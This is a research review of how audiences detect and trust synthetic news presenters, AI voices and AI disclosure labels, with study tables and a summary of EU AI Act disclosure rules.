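All of these reactions depend on what viewers notice, and there is less to notice in the newest generated faces. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested clips of one person speaking to a camera, making an official statement or giving a studio interview. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, labelled muted five-second clips as real or fake. They recognised 52.6% of the synthetic clips, which came from seven recent video generators. In two other collections, built around face swaps and animated faces, they recognised 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes.

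Volunteers in the study by Shykula and colleagues called 52.6% of the synthetic clips fake but only 24.0% of the real ones, so they were about twice as likely to suspect a synthetic clip. The researchers call 52.6% barely above chance, but people guessing at random would call real and synthetic clips fake equally often. With equal numbers of each, these volunteers would be right about 64% of the time.

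Other studies allow the same comparison. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people silent clips of film, historical and natural scenes, some made with Google's Veo 3. *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* (2026) includes a test in which ten people judged videos of real speakers after a program had changed their lip movements to match different words. Wegmann and colleagues asked viewers whether the video had been digitally altered and allowed "don't know" as an answer.

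| Study | Synthetic material | Synthetic clips called fake or altered | Real clips called fake or altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wegmann and colleagues | Presenter with a synthetic face and voice, 2023 technology | 54% | 14% |
| *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* | Real speakers with altered lips | 35–37% | 8% |
| Shykula and colleagues | People speaking, all seven generators | 53% | 24% |
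| Shykula and colleagues | People speaking, most convincing generator | 25% | 24% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | General scenes from Veo 3 | 43% | 36% |

The most convincing generator in Shykula and colleagues' test was a version of Lightricks' LTX 2.3 that animates a still image. Volunteers called its clips fake about as often as they called real footage fake, so on average they could not tell the difference. A producer could use the same method to animate a photograph of a real newsreader. But the volunteers caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, another recent generator. They caught even more from some older programs that animate faces, including 94.2% of LivePortrait's clips in one of the collections. An average across generators is therefore a poor guide to how often viewers will detect a particular AI presenter.

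Smaller pieces of evidence also suggest that people often fail to recognize synthetic faces. In *SynthForensics* (2026), participants flagged synthetic videos of people only 40.2% of the time when the videos were shown beside real footage. In *BabelFake* (2026), people judged the output of two face-swapping tools to be real half the time. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), which reviewed nine earlier studies of still faces, reports that untrained people often performed near chance on high-quality fakes.

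A real bulletin differs from these tests in ways that could make a synthetic presenter easier or harder to spot. It lasts longer than five seconds and has sound, which gives the presenter more chances to make a mistake. Shykula and colleagues excluded clips with captions or logos, but in a real bulletin these might make a synthetic presenter look more official. Their volunteers were also looking for fakes, which people don't normally do when they watch the news.

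The flaws that make a synthetic face unpleasant also reveal that it is synthetic. At the imaginary Harbour TV, the viewer who found Mia stiff had some reason to wonder whether she was real, unlike his neighbour, who took her for a real person. In Wegmann and colleagues' final experiment, people who thought the video had been altered tended to find the message less credible (a correlation of −0.40), although distrust of the message may also have made them suspect the video. If the face improves until nobody notices anything odd, viewers will no longer feel uneasy or have that clue that the presenter is synthetic. They will then judge the presenter as they would a human, which helps honest broadcasters and forgers equally.

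Suspicion also becomes a poor guide to which clips are synthetic. Suppose that one in ten clips in a social media feed is synthetic and that users judge them as accurately as Shykula and colleagues' volunteers did. Out of 100 clips, users would suspect about 5 of the 10 synthetic ones and 22 of the 90 real ones. About four in five suspected clips would therefore be real, and human newsreaders would lose trust because of other people's fakes. Many users may not realise how unreliable their judgement is, and *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) links overconfidence in spotting AI video to intentions to share.

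## How the voice affects trust

Radio and podcast listeners can't see a presenter's face, clothes or studio, so audio experiments can isolate the effect of a synthetic voice on trust from these visual cues, although the script and the station's name still matter. In the radio weather experiment, listeners rated a Mac computer voice less credible than a human newscaster. With newer voices, that gap has mostly disappeared among people who don't know whether the voice is synthetic. Reactions vary much more once they find out.

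### What listeners judge in a voice

People form impressions of a voice within a second. *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?* (Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann, 2025), a review of 24 studies of human and artificial voices, cites evidence that listeners start to judge dominance after 25 milliseconds of sound, while judgements of trustworthiness build up over as much as 800 milliseconds.

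No single feature makes a voice sound trustworthy. In short English greetings, a higher pitch or rising intonation often helped. In public speaking, which is closer to newsreading, two of the three studies that measured pitch found lower voices more trustworthy, and the third found no reliable link. Faster speech also helped in two of the three public-speaking studies that measured speed, but one of those two used a single speaker. Only six of the 24 studies in the review clearly defined trust, which may be one reason their results are hard to reconcile.

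Listeners also notice how confident a speaker sounds. *Paralinguistic Features Communicated through Voice can Affect Appraisals of Confidence* (Guyer, Briñol and colleagues, 2021) reports that confident people speak faster, louder and at a lower pitch, and let their intonation fall at the end of a sentence. When Guyer's team digitally lowered a speaker's pitch, listeners found the speaker more confident and were more persuaded by the message. In conversation, such cues give some indication of whether a speaker is right. In one trivia experiment, people who gave wrong answers used rising intonation twice as often as falling intonation. But speech software and trained newsreaders can both read a false script as firmly as a true one, so a confident tone is a poor guide to accuracy in any bulletin.

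Accent can affect belief in the report as well as in the speaker. *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?* (Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete, 2024) describes an earlier finding that people judged unfamiliar statements less credible when they heard them in a foreign accent. According to *Comprehension under threat*, listeners may be biased against such accents because they stereotype the speaker's group or because they dislike the extra effort of understanding. Lorenzoni and colleagues tested the effort explanation using repetition, which makes statements seem truer. The effect was similar for native and foreign accents, which counts against that explanation.

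A broadcaster can give a synthetic presenter whichever accent its audience prefers. It could also match the voice to each listener, which might increase trust. *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices* (Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff, 2025) found that people liked and trusted voices more when those voices were similar to their own.

Listeners used to be able to recognize synthetic voices by their rhythm and intonation. In *The Human Takes It All* (Kühne, Fischer and Zhou, 2020), one participant compared a voice to "someone reading something that they don't really understand". Current synthetic voices have fewer such faults and may be clearer than human ones. AIP Publishing describes a 2026 study by Patti Adank and Han Wang in which cloned voices were easier to understand over background noise than the people they copied, which could help people follow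 the news on a car radio.

### Trust before listeners know

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) compared human and AI voices in three experiments, each with 50 listeners in the UK. The researchers made the AI voices with ElevenLabs software. The first experiment mixed 40 human recordings with 40 invented voices. The second used the same human recordings with a clone of each speaker's voice, made from about four minutes of speech. Every voice read one sentence from a standard passage.

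Listeners rated how trustworthy and dominant each voice sounded, from 0 to 100, before they learned that some voices were AI. They then judged whether each voice was human.

| | Invented voices | Human voices, same experiment | Cloned voices | Human voices, same experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 57.9 | 53.8 | 58.9 | 57.1 |
| Dominance | 58.1 | 40.4 | 49.4 | 44.0 |
| Judged to be human | 41% | 81% | 58% | 62% |

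Both cloned and invented AI voices sounded significantly more dominant than the human voices. The invented voices also sounded significantly more trustworthy, but the clones' smaller advantage in trust could be due to chance. Listeners identified the invented voices as AI much more easily than the clones, so a voice apparently doesn't need to pass for human to make a good first impression.

The choice of human speakers probably favoured the AI. The speakers came from a speech database and were 23 years old on average, while the invented AI voices were of a type that producers use for advertisements and audiobooks. Listeners may have been comparing a narrator's delivery with that of ordinary young people. AI voices cloned from these speakers had a lead in dominance less than a third as large as that of the invented voices. Lavan and colleagues also removed breaths and hesitations from the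 recordings, which may have made the human speakers sound less natural. Comparing the AI voices with an experienced newsreader would be a harder test.

To measure how well listeners could tell the voices apart, the researchers used a statistic called *d′* ("d prime"), which allows for a general habit of answering "human":

*d′* = *z*(share of human voices judged human) − *z*(share of AI voices judged human)

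Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For the clones, 62% and 58% become about 0.31 and 0.20, so *d′* is about 0.10. A *d′* of zero would mean that listeners could not tell the difference. The average *d′* for the invented voices was 1.30. A third experiment mixed all 120 voices, and listeners judged 72% of the human voices, 70% of the clones and 39% of the invented voices to be human.

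Realistic clones also made people doubt real speakers. Listeners judged 81% of the human recordings to be real when they were mixed with invented voices, but only 62% of the same recordings when they were mixed with clones. Cloned voices could therefore reduce trust in human newsreaders in the same way as synthetic video.

A clone used as a presenter also has to sound like a particular person. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), participants thought a clone and a real recording came from the same person about 80% of the time, and identified AI voices as AI only about 60% of the time. Regular listeners may be better at detecting a clone of a newsreader they have heard for years. Lavan and colleagues point out that people recognise familiar voices well, and that a clone that convinces strangers may not convince someone who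 knows the speaker.

Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, gave 47 Americans the more demanding task of marking the parts of a recording that sounded artificial. Five of the 20 clips were authentic, five were fully synthetic and ten spliced real and synthetic speech together. Listeners marked only 8.3% of the speech in the fully synthetic clips but 29.3% of the synthetic speech in the spliced clips, perhaps because they could compare it with the real speech around it.

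Erscoi and Kinnunen describe the 8.3% of synthetic speech that listeners marked as below chance, but listeners marked only 3.6% of the authentic speech. They noticed a small difference and were very reluctant to mark anything. The researchers used the listeners' combined marks to class all five synthetic clips as partly synthetic, since a clip counted as fully synthetic only if marks covered more than 70% of it. Listeners also rated the synthetic clips much lower for qualities such as expressiveness and clarity. People can evidently find a voice worse without concluding that it is artificial.

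On a random half of trials, listeners saw the label "This originates from a verified source", to test whether reassurance would make them less alert. The label appeared on real and synthetic clips alike, so it could not help anyone tell them apart. It had no reliable effect on detection or quality ratings, although listeners spent about 32 seconds less on clips that carried it. Everyone in the study knew they were listening for artificial speech, so such a label might be more reassuring to people who are just listening to the news.

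*Majority of Radio Listeners Unbothered By AI Voices On-Air* (Radio Ink, 2026) describes a much larger comparison from the radio industry. In May and June 2026, the research company Crowd React Media played short recordings to 1,326 weekly radio listeners aged 18 to 45. Half heard a professional voice actor and half heard an AI voice. One script promoted a station's gas card giveaway, and the other was a Mother's Day reminder.

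Of those who heard the actor, 59% thought the voice was human, as did 55% of those who heard the AI. With about 663 people in each group, the margin of error on that four-point gap is about five points, so the gap could be due to chance. The two groups' ratings for credibility, authenticity and professionalism were also within a few points of each other. The only significant difference was that 33% found the human version funny, compared with 26% for the AI version.

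This is good evidence that listeners accept an AI voice in a station promotion, but weaker evidence about news, because a listener loses little by believing a Mother's Day reminder. Some AI voices are also less convincing. PPC Land reported that only 37% of listeners took the AI voice for human in a test of audio advertisements that the advertising company Azerion commissioned in the UK.

In *Who cares about artificial intelligence?*, Ahrens-Schwabe, Kosch and colleagues (2026) found only minute differences in how audiobook listeners rated literary excerpts read by AI voices and by professional actors, even though longer recordings give listeners more time to notice flat or repetitive delivery. This is encouraging for broadcasters because fiction needs more varied expression than a news bulletin. However, the listeners were judging a performance, so their ratings don't show whether they would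 believe facts read by an AI voice.

### Trust after listeners know

Crowd React Media then told participants which voice they had heard. It also asked everyone two broader questions, about stations that use AI voices and about AI voices in advertising and media generally.

| Question | More favourable or positive | No change or neutral | Less favourable or negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clip, after learning the voice was human | 48% | 48% | 4% |
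| The clip, after learning the voice was AI | 25% | 55% | 20% |
| A station, if it used AI voices | 21% | 47% | 33% |
| AI voices in advertising and media | 44% | 30% | 26% |

Learning that the clip was AI did little harm on balance, since slightly more people warmed to it than turned against it. The human voice gained much more when people learned it was human. But more people said that AI voices would lower their opinion of the station than raise it. Radio Online's *Study Listeners Struggle to Spot AI Voiceovers* (2026) notes that critics often mentioned trust, authenticity and the replacement of human workers rather than the sound of the voice. One told the researchers, "It feels like the station is lying to listeners". Another accepted AI for short announcements and commercials but not for an on-air personality, which is arguably closer to a newsreader.

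*New research reveals Australians’ concerns about authenticity and trust in Voice AI* (2026) reports similar feelings among Australian listeners. ADM+S, a research centre for automated decision-making, surveyed 61 people, and many said they felt "disappointed and cheated" when they realised a voice was AI. Respondents were more worried about AI voices in factual content than in fiction or lifestyle programmes, which suggests that news may provoke stronger objections than Crowd React's promotions did. However, ADM+S recruited through an open invitation, which probably attracted people with strong opinions, and the researchers say the sample does not represent Australians in general.

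Several podcast listeners interviewed by the audience research company Edison Research said they would feel "cheated" or "robbed" if a host they had believed was human turned out to be AI, according to Radio Ink's *Edison’s Evolving Ear Finds Limits to AI Acceptance in Audio*. They accepted AI for editing and transcription but regarded hosting as a human job. The article also cites a Sounds Profitable survey in which 47% of listeners said they would be less likely to continue with a favourite podcast if it introduced AI voices, while 21% said they would be more likely. These people were predicting their own behaviour, and some might keep listening anyway.

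*Voices of Authority?!* (Hebbel-Seeger, 2026) appears to show the opposite. In this experiment, 60 people heard the same five-and-a-half-minute educational podcast, in which two synthetic hosts discussed AI-generated videos in higher education. One group knew that AI had made the podcast, and the other received no information about its origin. On five-point scales, the informed group reported less need to check the facts (2.00 versus 2.57). They also rated the hosts higher for trustworthiness (3.11 versus 2.68) and expertise, and had more confidence in the content, but none of these three differences was significant.

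The fact-checking result (*p* = 0.038) is fragile, because four independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about 19% of the time. The direction of the findings is also uncertain, because a note to the results defines 1 as "fully agree" and 5 as "fully disagree". On that scale, every finding would be reversed, and the informed group would have trusted the hosts less and felt more need to check. Hebbel-Seeger consistently describes higher trust in the text, so the note may be wrong.

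Even if the text is right, the participants were unusual. Most were under 30, and 52 of the 60 said they were very familiar with generative AI. They may have seen AI as competent, or felt that they knew the subject well enough not to check. Less checking isn't necessarily good, because AI-written podcasts can contain errors that sound confident. The experiment also could not reproduce the bond people form with a host over months of listening. Hebbel-Seeger cites research in which slips and hesitations strengthened that bond, and a listener who learns that software generated the slips might well feel cheated.

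Part of the disagreement could come from when listeners learned that the voice was AI. Hebbel-Seeger's informed group knew while listening, whereas the Australians described finding out later. Someone who finds out later also learns that the broadcaster let them believe otherwise. In the audiobook experiment, where there was no such deception to discover, expecting a human or an AI narrator made no difference to how people rated either kind of voice.

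Timing can't explain everything, because the word "AI" sometimes lowers ratings by itself. ContentGrip's *Studio Resonate reveals the real impact of AI voices in advertising* describes a test in which human voices labelled as AI lost as much favour as real AI voices, so listeners were reacting to what they believed about the voice. ContentGrip is a marketing site and the test came from the advertising industry, but the result fits Crowd React's, in which voices with nearly equal ratings drew different reactions once people knew their origin. For a short script, a broadcaster now loses little trust by using a good AI voice while listeners are unaware of it. Once they know, the loss depends more on what they think of AI, and on whether they feel deceived, than on how the voice sounds.

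## How disclosure changes trust

An AI label can change how people react to a news bulletin even when its words, sound and picture stay the same. Most experiments on these labels have used written news, and most found that labels reduced trust slightly.

A label can lower trust by suggesting that no journalist checked the report. A viewer who sees "AI-generated" on a bulletin might assume that software chose the story and wrote the script as well as producing the presenter. But a label could also raise trust by triggering the machine heuristic. *Or they could just not use it?* (Toff and Simon, 2023) quotes an editor at a German news site who thought that some readers preferred the "mechanical accuracy" of technology to journalists who make mistakes or have an ideology.

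A label might also make people suspect that someone is trying to manipulate them. Morosoli, van der Goot and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Transparency Dilemma* by showing 207 people political or non-political news labelled as the work of either AI or a human journalist. For both kinds of news, people rated the source as less credible under the AI label than under the human one, but the study found no increase in feelings of manipulation. With so few people, it had only about a 30% chance of detecting a standardised difference of 0.2, so it could have missed a small increase. It also had no unlabelled group, so part of the gap in credibility could come from the human label raising trust.

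### Being AI-made and being called AI-made

Researchers can separate the effect of AI authorship from the effect of the label with a crossed design, in which some AI work is unlabeled and some human work is falsely labeled as AI-generated.

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested AI labels on 1,976 Americans in 2023. They took eight true stories from mainstream outlets and eight false ones from fact-checking sites, and had ChatGPT write a second version of each headline. Each participant saw one version of every headline. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels on all the AI headlines, and others saw labels on half the AI headlines and, wrongly, on half the human ones. Participants rated either how accurate the headlines were or how likely they were to share them, on six-point scales.

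Without labels, people rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the human originals. Labelling the AI headlines lowered their accuracy ratings by 0.21 points, which removed almost all of that lead. False AI labels lowered the ratings of human headlines by about 0.13 points on average. These figures come from slightly different comparisons, but together they give a rough picture:

| Accuracy rating compared with an unlabelled human headline | No label | Labelled as AI |
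|---|---|---|
| Written by a human | 0 | −0.13 |
| Written by ChatGPT | +0.23 | +0.02 |

People believed the headlines slightly more when AI wrote them, and less when they were labelled as AI-written. ChatGPT worked from the full text of each article, so the result shows that it could rewrite a headline well, but not whether it could report the news. In the advertising test, human voices labelled as AI lost as much favour as real AI voices, which suggests that labels can have a similar effect on audio.

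The "AI-generated" label reduced belief in true and false headlines by similar amounts, so it did not help people tell them apart. Labeling false headlines as "false" lowered ratings by 0.56 points, about three times as much as the AI label did, so people evidently did not take "AI-generated" to mean "untrue".

In March 2024, Altay and Gilardi recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain to find out what they took the label "AI-generated" to mean. Some participants saw labelled headlines with no explanation, while others first read a definition of the term. The table compares each group's headline ratings, which combine accuracy and willingness to share, with those of people who saw no labels.

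| What participants read about the label | Effect of the label on ratings |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.10 |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 |
| A journalist chose the topic and AI wrote a first draft from the journalist's sources | No significant effect |
| A journalist wrote the article and AI improved its clarity and style | No significant effect |

People who read no explanation of the label reacted much like those who read that AI had done everything. When asked what the label meant, those given no explanation also agreed most strongly that AI had written the whole article.

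Journalists may have written every word that a synthetic presenter reads, so if viewers make the same assumption as these readers, a caption that says only "AI-generated" could make them doubt a script written without AI. A caption such as "AI presenter, script written and checked by our journalists" might avoid some of the loss of trust. Wording seems to matter in other tests too. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* reports that people found "AI-generated" messages less credible than "AI-assisted" ones.

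### Trust in the outlet and the amount of detail

A label can also lower trust in the outlet. In 2023, Toff and Simon asked 1,483 Americans to read an AI-generated article about the film *Barbie*, a summit of world leaders or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. The byline named an invented outlet, Intelligent Press, and a random subset of readers saw a label stating that the outlet had used AI. On a scale from 0 to 10, average trust in the outlet was 5.9 without the label and 5.5 with it, a standardised difference of about 0.17.

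In Toff and Simon's study, ratings of the article's accuracy barely moved, from 2.06 to 2.03 on a four-point scale, and ratings of its fairness did not change significantly either. The accuracy result is compatible with Altay and Gilardi's finding that labels reduce perceived accuracy. Altay and Gilardi's 2024 participants lowered their accuracy ratings by 0.12 on a six-point scale, equivalent to about 0.08 on a four-point one. If Toff and Simon's labelled and unlabelled groups were about the same size, the 95% interval for their accuracy result runs from a fall of about 0.10 to a rise of 0.04, which includes a fall of 0.08.

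The loss of trust was greatest among people who already trusted the news and those who knew most about how journalists work. The label did not increase trust in the outlet among people who distrusted the news, which is evidence against the idea that the machine heuristic would win over people who think journalists are biased. Listing the articles that the AI had drawn on removed most of the loss of trust, perhaps because readers could see that the report was based on other journalism. A broadcaster could similarly show its sources on screen.

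These experiments measured reactions to AI news in 2023 and early 2024. Only 28% of Toff and Simon's participants had heard "a lot" about news organisations using AI to write articles, and those who had were more likely to think that AI wrote better than humans. Greater familiarity since then could have reduced the penalty, but there is little research to judge by. The review *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* found only ten studies of disclosure cues, many of which did not separate the effect of disclosure from the effect of authorship.

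In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tested whether more detailed disclosure helps. They recruited 40 people to read short political and lifestyle articles that AI had either lightly edited or largely written. Everyone first read four articles with no disclosure. One group then read eight with a one-line disclosure, and the other read eight with a paragraph describing what the AI had done, confirming that a human had reviewed the article, and giving an address for reporting errors. The researchers excluded from the analysis six people who missed the disclosure in at least one session despite being told to read it.

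| Measure | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.57 | 10.70 | 10.69 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.94 | 10.16 | 9.18 |
| Chose to check the source of an article | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Chose to subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Only the detailed disclosure reduced trust, and only for lifestyle articles. This is surprising because Altay and Gilardi found that explaining AI's limited role removed the penalty. The detailed disclosures may have reduced trust because they revealed more AI involvement than readers would have guessed. For lightly edited articles, the one-line disclosure mentioned only an extra layer of editing, while the detailed one listed help with structure, language and fact-checking.

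The sample is also very small. Judging by the subscription figures, 16 people saw the one-line disclosure and 18 saw the detailed one. Subscriptions fell most clearly for largely AI-written articles with a detailed disclosure, where 4 of the 18 people subscribed. The articles without disclosures always came first, so tiredness or practice could have affected comparisons with them. The experiment is a reason to test long disclosures before using them, but it can't show that more detail generally reduces trust.

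People can check a source without distrusting the article. In interviews, participants mentioned interest in the topic more often than trust as a reason for checking. Disclosures that lead people to look at the evidence may be useful even when they lower an outlet's ratings.

### Labels on video

*How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust* (2026), from Hohai University in China, comes closest to testing a labelled synthetic presenter. The researchers used OpenAI's Sora to make a short video explaining the Pomodoro Technique, a time-management method. 617 students aged 18 to 25 watched it in high or low picture quality, with or without a prominent "AI-generated" label in the corner. They then rated how authentic it seemed and how much they trusted it, on seven-point scales.

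The researchers conclude that the label reduced perceived authenticity (effect = −0.214, *p* = 0.029) but did not directly affect trust (effect = −0.130, *p* = 0.216). However, the published figures suggest that trust did fall.

The problem lies in how to read the statistical model. It includes an interaction, a term that allows the label to have a different effect on high-quality and low-quality video. If the researchers coded each condition as 0 or 1, the −0.130 describes only the video coded 0, which was the low-quality one. For the high-quality video, the interaction has to be added:

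effect on trust in the high-quality video = −0.130 + (−0.143) = −0.273

The reported *p*-values fit this coding. They imply standard errors of about 0.105 for the label and 0.148 for the interaction. The second is about √2 times the first, as it should be with 0-and-1 coding and four groups of nearly equal size. The same calculation gives the label's effect on the other outcomes:

| Effect of the label, in points out of 7 | Low-quality video | High-quality video | Average |
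|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived authenticity | −0.21 | −0.37 | −0.29 |
| Trust | −0.13 | −0.27 | −0.20 |
| Intention to adopt such content | +0.09 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| Intention to share | −0.04 | −0.18 | −0.11 |

On average, the label lowered trust by about 0.20 points (95% interval roughly 0.06 to 0.35). The standardised difference was about 0.22, close to the loss of outlet trust in Toff and Simon's experiment. It would also be odd for authenticity to fall without trust, because the students' answers to the two sets of questions were so closely related that the researchers had trouble separating them. The label seemed to hurt the high-quality video more, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

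*From AI labels to trust* also reports that labels on AI-generated videos reduced perceived authenticity but not trust. It measured the same outcomes and describes nearly the same pattern, so it may not be independent evidence.

On average, the label did not significantly change whether the students intended to adopt or share such content. So a small loss of trust may change little about what people do, and PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages* reports that labels did not stop people from believing such messages. But the video gave advice on managing time, which is uncontroversial and easy to try, so the students had less reason to care who made it than viewers of a report about an election or a war would have.

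### When a label makes false claims more believable

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, found that an AI label had a worse effect than slightly reducing trust in everything, which would at least encourage caution. In spring 2024, they asked 433 people in China to rate eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, written by GPT-4 in the style of the social network Weibo. Four posts were accurate and four were based on debunked rumours. The survey software randomly added a red label to some posts that read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI".

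On a five-point scale, the label lowered the credibility ratings of true posts by 0.21 points and raised those of false posts by about 0.71. Without labels, people rated the true posts about 0.84 points higher than the false ones. With labels, they rated the false posts 0.09 points higher, which was not a significant difference, so their ratings no longer distinguished true posts from false ones.

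Lin and Zhang suggest that the label triggered the machine heuristic, which made false claims seem objective, while true posts lost credibility because readers missed a human expert's explanation. It isn't obvious why the heuristic wouldn't help true posts too. A simpler possibility is that the label made readers less sure of their own judgement, so they moved their ratings towards the middle of the scale. The researchers had used a pretest to select false posts with low credibility scores and true posts with high ones, so this shift would have raised the ratings of false posts and lowered those of true ones.

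Attitudes to AI offer some evidence for the machine heuristic. For the food posts, the label raised belief in false claims by 1.42 points among people with relatively mild objections to AI, but by only 0.69 points among people with stronger objections. Uncertainty alone would not obviously produce that difference. But the evidence is limited, because attitudes did not significantly change the label's effect on false posts about disease.

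The result conflicts with Altay and Gilardi's, whose American participants believed labelled headlines less whether they were true or false. Lin and Zhang think favourable attitudes to AI in China may explain the difference. The studies also used different topics and label wordings, and an effect based on four false posts could change if the study used four others. Before anyone relies on the result, researchers should repeat the experiment with many more posts and in several countries. If the result holds for video, labelling a synthetic presenter could make a false bulletin more believable, which is the opposite of what lawmakers intend.

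### What the law requires

The main rule in the European Union is Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful.

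This definition covers invented presenters even though they don't resemble any particular person, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published in July. The guidelines treat a person who could plausibly exist as "existing" and explicitly include realistic AI-generated avatars. They also cover cloned voices, and one of their examples is AI-generated audio of a newspaper podcast's regular presenters discussing the news.

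Applied to news, the rules work out roughly as follows:

| Material | Label required? |
|---|---|
| Realistic clone of a newsreader | Yes |
| Realistic invented presenter | Yes, if viewers could take it for a real person |
| Obvious cartoon presenter | Probably not |
| AI-written article on a public matter that no human has reviewed | Yes |
| AI-written article that an editor has reviewed and taken responsibility for | No |
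| Deepfake that a private person posts for non-professional reasons | No |

Viewers or listeners must be able to notice the disclosure without special tools, so a hidden digital watermark is not enough. The disclosure must appear no later than when they first see or hear the deepfake. Artistic and satirical works can use a less intrusive disclosure, but news reporting cannot. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Content generated before 2 August 2026 does not need a label.

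Separate rules require suppliers of generative AI systems to add machine-readable marks to the output. Suppliers of systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. China also requires service providers to mark content that AI has generated or synthesised. Lin and Zhang cite 2025 rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China.

The European rules could mislead viewers about where AI was involved. A broadcaster can publish an AI-written article without a label if an editor has properly reviewed it, but must label a realistic synthetic presenter reading a script written entirely by journalists. Someone who assumes that a labelled report was fully automated would trust the synthetic presenter's report less, although humans did more of the reporting. The Act requires disclosure that the content is artificial, but that duty does not stop a broadcaster from also saying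 who wrote and checked the script.

### Why honest outlets pay for disclosure

Toff and Simon describe a "paradox" of AI disclosure. More than 80% of their participants wanted news organisations to tell audiences when they used AI, yet readers who saw a label disclosing AI use trusted the outlet less, so an outlet could have avoided this loss of trust by not disclosing its use of AI.

A simple model shows when secrecy pays. Suppose that a label costs an outlet *c* points of trust, that being caught without one costs *L* points, and that the chance of being caught is *q*. If trust is all the outlet cares about, it does better by hiding its use of AI when:

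*q* × *L* < *c*

In Toff and Simon's experiment, disclosure lowered trust by about 0.4 points (*c*). If being caught lowered it by 2 points, which is only a guess, outlets would lose less trust on average by hiding their use of AI whenever the chance of discovery (*q*) was below 20%. As synthetic faces and voices become harder to detect, *q* falls and secrecy becomes more tempting.

An established broadcaster has a lot to lose from being caught, and the anger of listeners who felt cheated by undisclosed AI voices suggests that this loss could be large. An anonymous account has almost nothing to lose, because its owner can abandon it and open another. Fines add to the loss, but only for people the authorities can identify and reach. The law therefore puts most pressure on visible organisations, which already had the strongest reason to be honest.

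People who use AI without disclosing it could gain even more if labels on some reports made audiences assume that everything else was human-made and reliable. Altay and Gilardi tested this and found that putting AI labels on some headlines did not significantly change the ratings of unlabelled ones. Unlabelled AI headlines in their experiment still avoided the penalty that came with a label.

An outlet that does not disclose its use of AI may still lose trust, because audiences may suspect AI anyway. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real photograph or a matching AI image. People who thought the image was AI-generated rated the outlet's quality about 10 percentage points lower, even when the photograph was real. Labels modestly reduced this penalty. However, the study did not randomly assign beliefs about the image, so some participants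 may have suspected AI because they already thought poorly of the outlet. If suspicion does lower ratings, disclosure will do less damage to trust relative to staying silent as more people assume that any polished video could be AI.

The burden of disclosing AI use may also discourage people from using it. In *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of labels on social media, 12 creators considered a disclosure requirement proportionate, but 8 said that having to give details could put them off using AI in future. One viewer reported trusting AI content less even when the publisher had disclosed it voluntarily. That caution may be justified, since disclosure is meant to help people judge a report, not to preserve their trust in it.

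The penalty is unfair when it comes from a false belief, such as that nobody checked the script. Broadcasters can reduce that part of *c* by briefly explaining what AI did, naming the editor responsible and showing their sources. A covert operator can copy the wording, so these assurances help only if viewers can check them or already know the organisation giving them.

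## How the institution behind the presenter affects trust

Viewers rarely see how journalists put a bulletin together, so many judge it by the name of the organisation that broadcasts it. A trusted outlet can make a synthetic presenter more credible, because viewers assume that its editors checked the script. But the presenter can also reduce trust in the outlet if viewers take it as a sign of cost-cutting or careless editing. Researchers have tested both effects, though almost entirely with written news.

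The closest evidence from video is Chen and colleagues' third experiment, in which a more credible endorsement made viewers feel about as close to a 3D digital anchor as to a human one. But an endorsement is different from a news outlet, and viewers may feel close to a presenter without trusting it.

### What a trusted name adds

Merle, Schneider and Krueger (2026), in *Are all uses of AI created equal?*, varied both the outlet and the wording of an AI label in one experiment. In it, 415 Americans read a 120-word report about a new clothing trend, presented as either a Reuters article or a blog post by a company called Big Valley Marketing. A label near the headline called the report "AI-generated", "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced", and a footnote explained the terms. Participants then rated the source on ten pairs of opposites, such as "honest–dishonest", and rated how believable, accurate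 and authentic the message was. The researchers call the first rating source credibility, but the report had no presenter, so the rating is closer to a measure of trust in the outlet.

| What varied | Trust in the outlet (out of 7) | Credibility of the report (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet | Reuters 5.21, blog 4.61 | No significant difference |
| Label | No significant difference | "Influenced" 5.03, "assisted" 4.41, "generated" 3.85 |

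The Reuters name raised trust in the source without clearly making the report more credible. The label affected the report's credibility but had no clear effect on trust in the source. The standardised difference is about 0.35 for the outlet and 0.76 for "influenced" against "generated". The label's effect on credibility varied somewhat with the outlet (*p* = 0.03), so the outlet may have slightly affected the report's credibility under some labels.

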